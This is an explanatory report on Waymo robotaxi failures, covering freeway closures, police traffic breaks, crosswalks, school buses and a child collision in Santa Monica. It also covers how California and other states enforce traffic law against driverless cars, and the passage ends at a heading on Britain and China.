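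In June, the safety researcher Koopman blamed Waymo's habits more than its software in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. Koopman wrote that this was the third time a quick fix at Waymo had been followed by more incidents and a recall. The earlier two cases involved flooded roads and stopped school buses. Koopman argued that a company that put safety first would have investigated on 11 April, after the first entry, instead of waiting for five more.

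In Waymo's defence, it restricted freeway driving after both groups of spring entries, months before any regulator ordered it to, and nobody was hurt. But a fault in shared software is rarely confined to one car, even if one car missing one sign may have looked like a fluke. Keeping the Phoenix fleet off freeways for a week would have meant little more than slower trips for passengers. Koopman's criticism has looked stronger since the autumn, when Waymo installed another update and had three more entries within three days.

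### Trying to pass a police traffic break

The DMV also based its order on an incident that involved no construction. On Interstate 280, near the southern edge of San Francisco, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break to clear debris. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes. Nobody can pass, so a gap opens in the traffic ahead where officers can work on the road.

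A Waymo reached the line of held traffic and tried to get round it. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes video from the front row of traffic that shows the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. One officer swerved into the gap to block it, and the Waymo eventually rejoined the stopped traffic. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

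Outlets disagree about the date of the traffic break. Potter gives Friday 6 November, while Rivers's account implies Tuesday 10 November, which is more likely to be right. Both writers put the traffic break one day after the three cars entered the closure on Route 101, which the recall documents date to 9 November. KQED's report of 17 November also places both events in the previous week. If the traffic break was on 10 November, the DMV's order took effect the next day.

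Software that has not learned what a traffic break is may treat a weaving patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle and try to pass it, as it normally would a slow vehicle. Jian and colleagues suspected a similar fault in how the research cars in China handled ambulances. Waymo's cars do recognise emergency vehicles, and the June update improved their response to them, but Waymo told NHTSA that this improvement applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. There was no construction zone on Interstate 280, so the improvement may not have applied there.

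Traffic breaks are routine for the Highway Patrol, and Hogan writes that anyone who drives on California's freeways for long enough will meet one. A Reddit user quoted by Potter was therefore generous to Waymo in calling the episode an interesting "corner case", a rare situation that designers can easily overlook. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to the state and was confused by the first, but still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A new driver can do this without knowing the name of the manoeuvre, because flashing lights and a police car across the lane make it clear enough what to do.

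Hogan doubts the Waymo would have hit anyone, since the cars are good at avoiding collisions. The danger is that officers walk onto a freeway to pick up debris because they believe nothing can get past the patrol cars.

A human driver who did this would probably have been pulled over quickly. Passing on the shoulder is a moving violation, and wilfully disobeying an officer's lawful signal is a misdemeanour in California. Potter does not mention any traffic citation for the Waymo.

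### An officer's hand signals

On the day Waymo filed the second closed-lane recall, it filed another over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions at a junction, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall, which appears to cover the same 4,488 vehicles.

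The sequence suggests a problem of memory. An officer holds up a hand, the car stops, and a van passes between them. A human driver knows that the officer is still behind the van, but if the software acts only on the signals it can detect at that moment, the car goes back to obeying the traffic light. If the light is green, the car sets off into traffic that the officer has just waved through.

Engineers can make the software remember the officer's instruction, but they then have to decide when it expires. A five-second limit could run out while a long lorry is still blocking the car's view of the officer, but without a limit the car could sit at the junction long after the officer had left, until someone intervened. A better rule would cancel the instruction only when the officer gives a new signal, or when the car has a clear view of the junction and detects no officer there. Waymo has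 not explained which approach it took.

In one of Hogan's harder cases, a bystander waves a car through a red light, so the software needs some way to tell who has authority. In another, an officer's detour leads up a ramp to a freeway that the car is not allowed to use. That case became more likely in November, when Waymo barred its cars from all freeways. A human driver would obey the officer and take the ramp, but a Waymo has to disobey the officer, break the freeway ban, or stop.

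A human driver who moved off after losing sight of an officer would be unlikely to face a criminal charge, because forgetting an instruction is not wilful disobedience. The driver would usually get a citation and a point for causing the crash, and an insurer would pay for the damage.

### Stopping in front of emergency crews

A robotaxi usually stops when none of its available moves looks acceptable. In a January 2023 letter opposing Waymo's expansion, well before the company's freeway troubles, San Francisco's county transport authority described emergency calls about driverless cars that were obstructing traffic or driving erratically. Some cars had blocked a lane through many changes of the lights, and others for hours. The authority warned, in a passage quoted in the California Assembly briefing, that the calls probably captured only a fraction of the stops, because most of the reported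 ones happened late at night with few witnesses, and many people would not think to ring 911 about a stationary car.

The reported stops were concentrated downtown, at junctions, and on streets with public transport or cycle routes. Many were also on the 12% of the city's streets that account for more than 68% of its severe and fatal crashes. The letter did not adjust for where the cars drove most, so busy streets would probably have had the most stops anyway. Stops on those streets still affected the city most, because a blocked lane on a bus route delays far more people than one on a quiet street.

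In August 2023 the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It thought this too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The pedestrian crash that ended the service happened less than two months later.

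Stopping usually makes sense for the car and its passengers, because a stationary car cannot run anyone over and other drivers on a slow street have time to go round it. But a fire engine needs far more room than a car, and on a street with cars parked along both sides, one stationary robotaxi can block it completely. The delay may harm people in a burning building several streets away, and software that compares only the risks around the car will not take them into account.

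Robotaxis are also most likely to stop at emergency scenes, where it is harder for the software to find an acceptable path. Hoses lie across the road, people walk in the traffic lanes, flashing lights interfere with the cameras and a firefighter may be waving cars the wrong way up the street. A human driver would roll down the window and follow the firefighter's instructions. In 2023 there was nobody in the driver's seat to take instructions, and crews had no guaranteed way to get an empty car moved. The legislature has since required dedicated phone lines and a way for responders to have a car moved.

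California requires drivers to pull over to the right and stop for an approaching siren. Failing to do so brings a fine of several hundred dollars and a point, and wilfully obstructing a firefighter is a misdemeanour. A driver who panicked and froze would probably only be ordered to move. Police can also have an abandoned car towed at the owner's expense.

### When many cars stop at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, halting and then taking turns. Waymo said afterwards that its cars follow the same rule but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During the outage, requests from across the fleet arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

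For one car on an ordinary day, asking remote staff for help is a sensible precaution that takes a few seconds. That can change quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 500 cars share 20 remote staff, who take half a minute over each question and can therefore answer 40 a minute. If each car asks for help once in every 20 minutes of driving, the staff get about 25 questions a minute. They can keep up, and only about a dozen cars are stopped at any time.

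If the dark signals make each car ask once in every 10 minutes of driving, 50 questions arrive each minute at first, ten more than the staff can answer. The queue grows until the cars still driving send only 40 questions a minute. By then, 100 of the 500 cars are standing still, each for two and a half minutes. If the cars ask twice as often, once in every five minutes of driving, the number standing still triples to 300, and each waits seven and a half minutes.

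Conditions on the streets would be worse than calculated, because a robotaxi waiting at a junction blocks the vehicles behind it, and some of those may be robotaxis that then need help too. Staff sent to retrieve a car have to drive through the same congestion. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't all wait for an answer from the same small group of people.

Waymo could hire enough staff for the worst hour of the year, but most of them would have little to do the rest of the time. It could also let the cars proceed without asking, which would remove the queue but also the human check. According to the Assembly briefing, Waymo has updated its software to help the cars interpret dark signals during a blackout. This is probably the right choice, since human drivers apply the rule for dark signals without asking anyone, provided the cars can tell a dark signal from one hidden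 by a lorry.

A human driver who stopped at each dark signal and waited their turn to cross would not have broken the law. One who stayed there for several minutes could in theory get a ticket for impeding traffic, although during a blackout an officer would be more likely to wave the driver on.

Until recently the DMV heard about such stops only through social media and the news. Its new rules require companies to report every "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. Nearly all of the Waymo stops during the outage ended without that kind of help, so the company would not have to report them under the new definition, even if a car had held up a fire engine for ten minutes.

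## How do robotaxis misjudge pedestrians, children and school buses?

Robotaxis have to stop for people without stopping so readily that they hold up traffic. Waymo's cars have driven past a pedestrian standing in a crosswalk and past school buses while children were getting on and off. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Giving way to people is harder for software than obeying a sign, because the car often has to start braking before it is clear what the person will do.

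### What yielding requires

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) towards a crosswalk with no traffic lights, and a woman is standing at the kerb. Braking comfortably, at 3 m/s², the car needs about 41 metres to stop. Emergency braking at 7 m/s² shortens that to about 17 metres, but the car behind may not be able to stop as quickly.

The software first has to detect the pedestrian. Cameras and lidar need a clear line of sight, and a parked van can hide a person until she is one step from the car's path. Better sensors on the car wouldn't solve this, so the only protection is to approach slowly enough to stop. Software can also lose track of someone it has already detected, as it did in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

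Next, the software predicts what she will do. It might use her position, her speed and the way she is facing to estimate a 50% chance that she will wait, a 40% chance that she will cross and a 10% chance that she will walk off along the pavement. It also needs to classify her consistently. In the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. Even a good prediction may come too late. At a normal walking pace, the woman at the kerb needs about two seconds to reach the middle of the nearest lane, and the robotaxi covers 31 metres in that time. If it waits until she is clearly walking, it may not have room to stop comfortably.

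The software then decides who goes first. Traffic law often determines this, but software that also weighs its predictions can override the law. If it predicts that a pedestrian will wait, driving on looks safe and saves time, even when the pedestrian has priority.

Finally, the pedestrian has to be able to tell that the car is going to stop. A human driver can nod or wave, but a robotaxi signals mostly through its speed. If it brakes gently from 41 metres away, she can watch it slow down for five seconds. If it starts braking only 17 metres away, it is still at full speed about two seconds before it stops, so a sensible person stays on the kerb. The software may then take her standing still as a sign that she doesn't want to cross.

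### Fowler's crosswalk

Something like this may explain what happened to Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post technology columnist, in San Francisco in 2024. Fowler used a marked crosswalk to get to work and to take his children to the park. He would step into it, look at an approaching Waymo and wait to see if it stopped. In one week, more than a dozen did not (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). The road has a 35 mph limit, and the cars sometimes passed while Fowler was stuck on a small median halfway across (account quoted in Pixel Envy, *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*).

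Waymo replied that its cars check for "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, and also consider the speed and distance of other vehicles. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* describes Fowler's method as taking one step from the kerb and then stopping, which removes the forward motion Waymo's software checks for. The test was fair, because many people cross this way when they don't trust a driver to stop, and children are taught to. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The statute requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian who is crossing, which leaves a little room for argument about someone who has paused, but not much if that person is already in the crosswalk.

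Waymo also said a car might not stop if the cars beside it were not yielding. Stopping alone on a multi-lane road can be dangerous, because the stopped car can hide the pedestrian from a driver in the next lane, who may then hit them. But if every driver followed this policy, nobody would stop first, and a pedestrian might have to wait at the kerb until the road was empty.

In California, a human driver caught failing to yield at a crosswalk would usually get a fine and a point. Many human drivers do it without being caught, particularly on fast, wide roads. The dozen failures Fowler counted at one crosswalk can't show whether robotaxis are worse, because the count doesn't include how many cars stopped or a comparable figure for human drivers. Waymo has also had two years to change its software since then. A good comparison would have the same pedestrian cross in the same way in front of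 robotaxis and human drivers. Researchers would need about 350 crossings in front of each to distinguish a fleet that yields 70% of the time from human drivers who yield 60% of the time.

### Driving on to get out of the bus's way

School buses ought to be easier to handle, because American states don't leave the decision to stop to a driver's judgement. When a bus's red lights flash and its stop arm swings out, traffic must stop and stay stopped, even if no child is visible. On an undivided road, this applies in both directions. The rule exists because children who get off may cross in front of the bus, where it hides them from passing traffic.

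On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a school bus that was letting children off. The bus's lights were flashing, and its stop arm and crossing control arm were out. The crossing control arm is a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a video of the incident. The Waymo stopped, then turned right slightly to clear the front corner of the bus. It turned left across the front, passing the crossing control arm near the children, then left again to drive down the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm.

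Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway and its lights and stop sign were not visible from the car, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. That could explain the first few metres. But the car kept going after it had turned across the front of the bus, when the front lights and then the stop arm should have come into view.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October based on a single incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and officials thought there had very likely been other incidents.

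Waymo explained the fault more fully in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. For example, the robotaxi should move if it is in the way of a bus that is trying to pull out. These features had caused no known trouble until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software with a different method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on past the flashing lights to get out of the way.

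The cars had detected the bus and yielded to it, but then a wrong prediction about the bus reversed the decision to yield. Engineers call this a regression, in which a change to one part of a program breaks another part that depended on it. Waymo could have caught it by testing the new software around enough school buses that were loading. But schools had been on holiday for much of the summer, so the cars may have met few such buses before the release.

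The first event that Waymo traced to the fault also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to issue a formal recall, after its Safety Board had reviewed, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. By then it knew of 12 citations connected to the fault and no collisions.

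### Austin's 19 violations

Cameras on Austin school buses recorded Waymos illegally passing them 19 times between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November 2025 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). The district has had cameras on all its buses since 2016, so it could count violations that most districts would miss (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). Education Week (2026) reported no documented violations in Los Angeles, but a district only knows about violations that its cameras or bus drivers record.

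Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In the worst case they described, a Waymo drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The car went through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had suspended service during those hours (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

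Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. The lawyers thought this showed that the update had failed, but some or all of the five cars may have been running the old software, because the last violation was on 14 November and Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November. Even so, Waymo had told the district that the problem was under control when many of its cars may not yet have had the update.

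The dates and totals suggest a different problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it recalled, the earliest from 25 September, and some of those may have come from Atlanta. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations must therefore have had another cause or not led to a citation that Waymo counted. Hafezizadeh, who spoke for the district in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. A car that never stops has probably failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and correcting how the software decides who goes first would not fix that. Waymo said the update included other improvements around school buses but did not describe them.

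Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and early December 2025, and Waymo's 19 were about one in 350 of them. If Waymo drove less than one in every 350 miles on those streets, its cars did worse than people. It probably did drive less than that, because its fleet was small in a city of about a million people, but nobody has published the mileage needed to check. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for a better figure, the number of times each Waymo had met a stopped school bus. NHTSA could then at least calculate how often the cars failed.

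If an officer catches a driver illegally passing a school bus in Texas, the fine is $500 to $1,250. A second conviction within five years carries a fine of $1,000 to $2,000, and the court can suspend the driver's licence for up to six months. If the driver seriously injures someone, the offence can bring up to a year in jail. Georgia has stricter penalties under a 2024 law. The fine is at least $1,000, a judge can impose up to 12 months in jail in addition to the fine or instead of it, and the conviction puts six points on the driver's licence. Drivers who accumulate 15 points in two years have their licences suspended.

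When Austin's cameras record a violation, the district mails the vehicle's registered owner a $300 ticket. Tickets for 19 violations total $5,700, but a person convicted 19 times in three months would have faced at least $18,500 in fines and probably lost their licence.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency best known for investigating plane crashes, began its own investigation. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order a recall. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's quick fixes on freeways, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

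The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin nearly two months after the software update. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. It was daylight and the road was dry. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

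The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited for an answer, a fourth driver passed the bus. A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the driver behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

This failure differed from the one covered by Waymo's recall, because the car had stopped and sent the right query to a remote assistant, who answered it incorrectly. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant made the error. NHTSA had seen the possibility, since on 3 December it asked about the role of remote assistance around school buses and how the staff or the software decided that a car could go.

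Waymo could reduce the risk by requiring more evidence for a "no" than for a "yes", because a mistaken "no" sends the car past children, while a mistaken "yes" keeps it waiting for perhaps half a minute. It would be reasonable to let one person keep the car stopped but require a second opinion before it moves, or to keep it stopped until its cameras show that the stop arms have folded. Relying on the cameras would also work when the staff are busy.

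Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, so it is hard to argue that the Waymo was unusually dangerous that morning. But those drivers acted separately, whereas Waymo's cars all share the same software and remote assistance procedure.

Two days later, the district reported another violation involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that on 25 March a Waymo passed an Austin bus that had stopped to load students, and that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. The board was still investigating in November and has not yet determined a probable cause.

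### NHTSA asks whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first school bus inquiry and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos to check whether the remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the update.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA kept its total confidential, but the agency's statement that a "majority" came after the fix gives some idea of the size. If officials counted all of Austin's 19 violations up to 14 November 2025, they must know of at least 20 later ones, probably more than have become public. They may have counted fewer of the 19, because their public summary mentions only eight citations from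 Austin.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If true, this is good evidence of progress. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Its schools were open for roughly 20 of the 33 weeks between late March and NHTSA's announcement, so at that rate the district alone would have recorded about 30. But Bot Mutiny could not check Waymo's claim, and a violation without a camera nearby usually produces no citation. NHTSA can compare the claim with Waymo's own records.

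Both statements could be true. The November update may have left several causes in place, and Waymo may have fixed them one at a time over the winter. In that case the cars now handle school buses much better, but children in Austin were getting on and off buses during the four months or so that Waymo took to find out what the update had missed.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's account, relayed by The Robot Report, the car detected her as soon as she emerged and braked hard. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it struck her, and that federal records contained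 one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child.

Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph removed about seven-eighths of the car's energy before it hit her, because energy rises with the square of speed. Waymo said a peer-reviewed model shows what a fully attentive human driver would have done in the same situation. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens investigation Waymo after robotaxi hits child* also covers this claim. Waymo put that driver's speed at impact at about 14 mph.

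| Speed at impact | Energy compared with 17 mph | Height of a fall that reaches the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (no braking) | 100% | 2.9 m |
| 14 mph (Waymo's attentive human) | 68% | 2.0 m |
| 6 mph (the robotaxi) | 12% | 0.4 m |

If the model is right, the human driver would have hit the child with more than five times the energy, which is roughly the difference between falling from a chair and falling from the top of a wardrobe. The comparison is rough because a car's bonnet gives way more than the ground does, and a child who is knocked over also hits the road.

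The NTSB's preliminary findings support Waymo's account of the braking. The board found that the car had detected the child and braked heavily, and it found no evidence of speeding, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026). Police said the child had entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, the Santa Monica Daily Press reported in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A human driver who was under the limit and braked hard in the same situation would probably not have got a ticket, although the family could have sued.

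### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

Waymo's comparison appears to begin when the child comes into view, with the human driver already doing 17 mph. It measures who brakes sooner, and the robotaxi does so by a wide margin. But a careful driver might have slowed down before the child was visible.

The Waymo would probably not have touched the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 mph. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 253 (289 minus 36). The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car braking equally hard from the same spot at 15.9 mph would have stopped just as it reached her.

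A person reacts more slowly and would have needed a lower speed to stop in time. If the robotaxi took half a second to start braking and then slowed by 7 metres per second every second, the child appeared about 7.4 metres ahead of it. A human driver who hit her at 14 mph would have started braking 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi. The same driver approaching at 12 mph would have stopped in 6.3 metres, about a metre short of her. The distances change with the assumed reaction time, but the driver doing 12 mph would still have stopped in time if the robotaxi had reacted in 0.2 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the child would have appeared at the same distance from the slower car, which nobody can know.

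Whether a careful driver would have chosen 12 mph depends on what was visible beforehand. When it opened its inquiry, NHTSA (2026) noted that the school was within two blocks and that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driving instructor would tell a learner to expect a child to run out. Even below the speed limit, California law requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions.

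The best answer to this objection is that it relies on hindsight, because city streets are lined with parked vehicles and any of them could hide a child. A robotaxi that passed them all at 12 mph would be too slow to be useful and would tempt the drivers behind to overtake. But Waymo would only need to slow down near schools, whose locations are fixed and whose hours are public, and the software can detect a crossing guard. Driving the last 200 metres past a school at 12 mph instead of 17 adds about 11 seconds to a trip.

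## Who gets the ticket when there is no driver?

Just after midnight on a Saturday in late September 2025, a Waymo made a U-turn in front of two police officers who were looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno. It turned from a left-turn-only lane, beside a sign forbidding U-turns. The officers switched on their flashing lights and the car stopped. One of them looked inside and saw no one.

Levenson and Rosenhall report in The New York Times that the officers who stopped the car used its voice link, as Waymo had trained them to do, and told a company representative about the turn. The representative thanked them and they drove away. Their department wrote on Facebook that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". A human driver would have paid roughly $240, including court fees, and received a point on their driving record. Waymo said that it had taken "immediate steps to address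 this", but did not say what those steps were.

### Why California had nobody to cite

California police could ticket only human drivers for moving violations, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. The rule makes sense for ordinary cars because it protects an owner who has lent the car to someone else.

The state's 2012 law on automated vehicles did provide a possible substitute for the driver. It defines the operator of a car with an empty driver's seat as the person who causes the technology to engage. In a robotaxi, that could mean the company, a technician at the depot or the passenger who presses the start button, and a court would have had to decide which. The San Bruno officers didn't test that definition. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol, one of the two, told The New York Times that enforcement felt as if it was "still in the beta-testing stage".

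A partial remedy, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), had been signed a year before the San Bruno stop, but police could not use its notice of noncompliance until July 2026. Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, had wanted police to be able to ticket driverless cars. Jalopnik reported that legislators weakened the bill late in the process, so that officers could only report a violation. According to the legislature's own analysis, the bill did not establish what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to pass it on. It also gave companies no procedure for contesting a notice.

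### How a notice of noncompliance works

California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, sets out the procedure, which takes effect on 1 July 2026. (The California Assembly briefing gives 1 January, but the DMV runs the scheme.) An officer who sees an alleged violation can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or can hand it to a company employee who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the police send the notice to the company's address.

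The notice records the alleged violation, number plate, time and place, and confirms that the ADS was driving. The company has 72 hours from receipt to forward it to the DMV. An officer who reasonably believed that the car's driving could injure someone can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses either deadline.

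The DMV can also demand evidence that an officer could rarely get from a human driver. According to the California Assembly briefing, the evidence includes video from the start of the stop, the car's speed and acceleration, its braking and steering commands, and how fast it was closing on anything in its path. In San Bruno, such records might have shown whether the car was preparing to make a U-turn as it approached the junction or changed plans at the last moment, two faults that engineers would need to fix differently.

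The procedure relies heavily on the company to send the DMV notices of its own alleged violations. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly briefing found it unclear how they could check that a notice had arrived. The deadline also runs from receipt, so a company might argue that it had not yet received a notice left unnoticed in a car. Police could remove both problems by sending the DMV a copy of every notice when they issue it.

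A notice does not automatically lead to a fine. According to the Assembly briefing, no penalties were specified and it was unclear what the DMV would do with the notices. In KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, the DMV says repeated or severe violations may lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to the loss of a permit, but does not define "repeated". KTVU called the notices tickets, although a ticket states how much the recipient must pay and how to contest it.

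Neither the DMV nor the police appear to have published the number of notices issued since July or announced a penalty based on one. Without a count, outsiders cannot tell whether officers have rarely seen the cars break the law or think the form is a waste of time.

### What the DMV can restrict

The DMV's powers over permits are much stronger, though by June 2026 it had used them against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Under the rules it finalised on 28 April 2026, as well as suspending or revoking a permit, it can cut the number of cars a company runs in an area, shorten its hours or require a member of staff in the car. It can also restrict where the cars operate, on what types of road and in what weather. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the fault.

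Regulators can therefore restrict only the driving that poses a danger. In California, for example, the DMV could now order a school-hours suspension like the one Waymo refused in Austin. The DMV's freeway ban in November 2026 did not stop Waymo's service on city streets.

A narrow restriction is also easier for officials to impose. In 2023, the DMV had to negotiate with Cruise to reduce its fleet. Today it could order such a reduction, and do so earlier, on weaker evidence than it would want before closing a whole service.

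### Emergency calls and closed areas

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and the company left one caller on hold for 53 minutes. According to the California Assembly briefing, Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

Since July 2026, companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know where the cars are and be able to immobilise one, move it as officials direct or let them move it. Companies must answer emergency workers who use the car's voice link within the same time. A company could have met that limit in San Bruno, where two officers had a question about one car, but during a blackout it needs enough staff to answer dozens of calls at once.

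Officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, which tells it to keep its cars out of an area. The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), gives the company two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. It sets no deadline for the cars to leave, although KTVU describes the rule as clearing the area within two minutes. A robotaxi stuck behind a fire engine might take much longer. The DMV cannot renew a company's permit or approve wider operating limits unless the company certifies that it meets the emergency requirements.

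These rules had been in force for three days when Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie then asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). One city supervisor wanted to go further and fine companies whose cars got in the way of emergency crews, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported.

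From July 2028, SB 1246, a state law signed on 30 September, will let a city or county sue a company that fails to send a technician promptly to a stranded car, or to warn the authorities when a fault affects much of its fleet. A court can fine the company up to $5,000 for each violation. The maximum rises to $10,000 per car if a robotaxi obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it was part of a pattern.

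*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, cites a robotaxi stranded near a burning field outside Redwood City in August 2025. A Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to reach and move it. That case might still escape the larger penalty, because the response time is counted only from when someone requests a technician. The law also penalises slow help rather than the driving error that made help necessary, so the owner of a robotaxi that made the San Bruno U-turn in 2028 would still pay nothing under SB 1246.

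### States where police can cite the company

Arizona and Texas changed their laws to let police cite robotaxis, and officers there can choose between a ticket and a warning, as they can with a human driver. Under Texas traffic law, the owner of the automated driving system is treated as the car's operator, whether or not the owner is in the car.

Georgia's traffic code has a similar effect. It defines an operator to include anyone who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to travel with its ADS engaged. The wording is close to California's from 2012, but Georgia puts it in the general definition of an operator, so the code's duties for operators apply to whoever sends the car out.

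Police still have to know about the law and have a practical way to use it. Arizona already allowed citations in June 2024, but Phoenix police recorded after the wrong-way stop that month that they could not cite a computer. The officer may have accepted Waymo's explanation about the roadworks, but the wording suggests that someone thought nobody could legally be cited. A form with a field for a driving licence number could give police that impression even where the statute doesn't.

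Cameras avoid the difficulty, as they did on Austin's school buses, because nobody has to decide who was driving.

A citation to the company settles who pays, but there is no driving licence to suspend. Texas addresses this with a 2025 law that requires companies to have state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially and lets the Texas DMV suspend or restrict that authorisation. So police can penalise a single illegal turn, and the DMV can act against the company if its vehicles keep making them.

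### Britain and China

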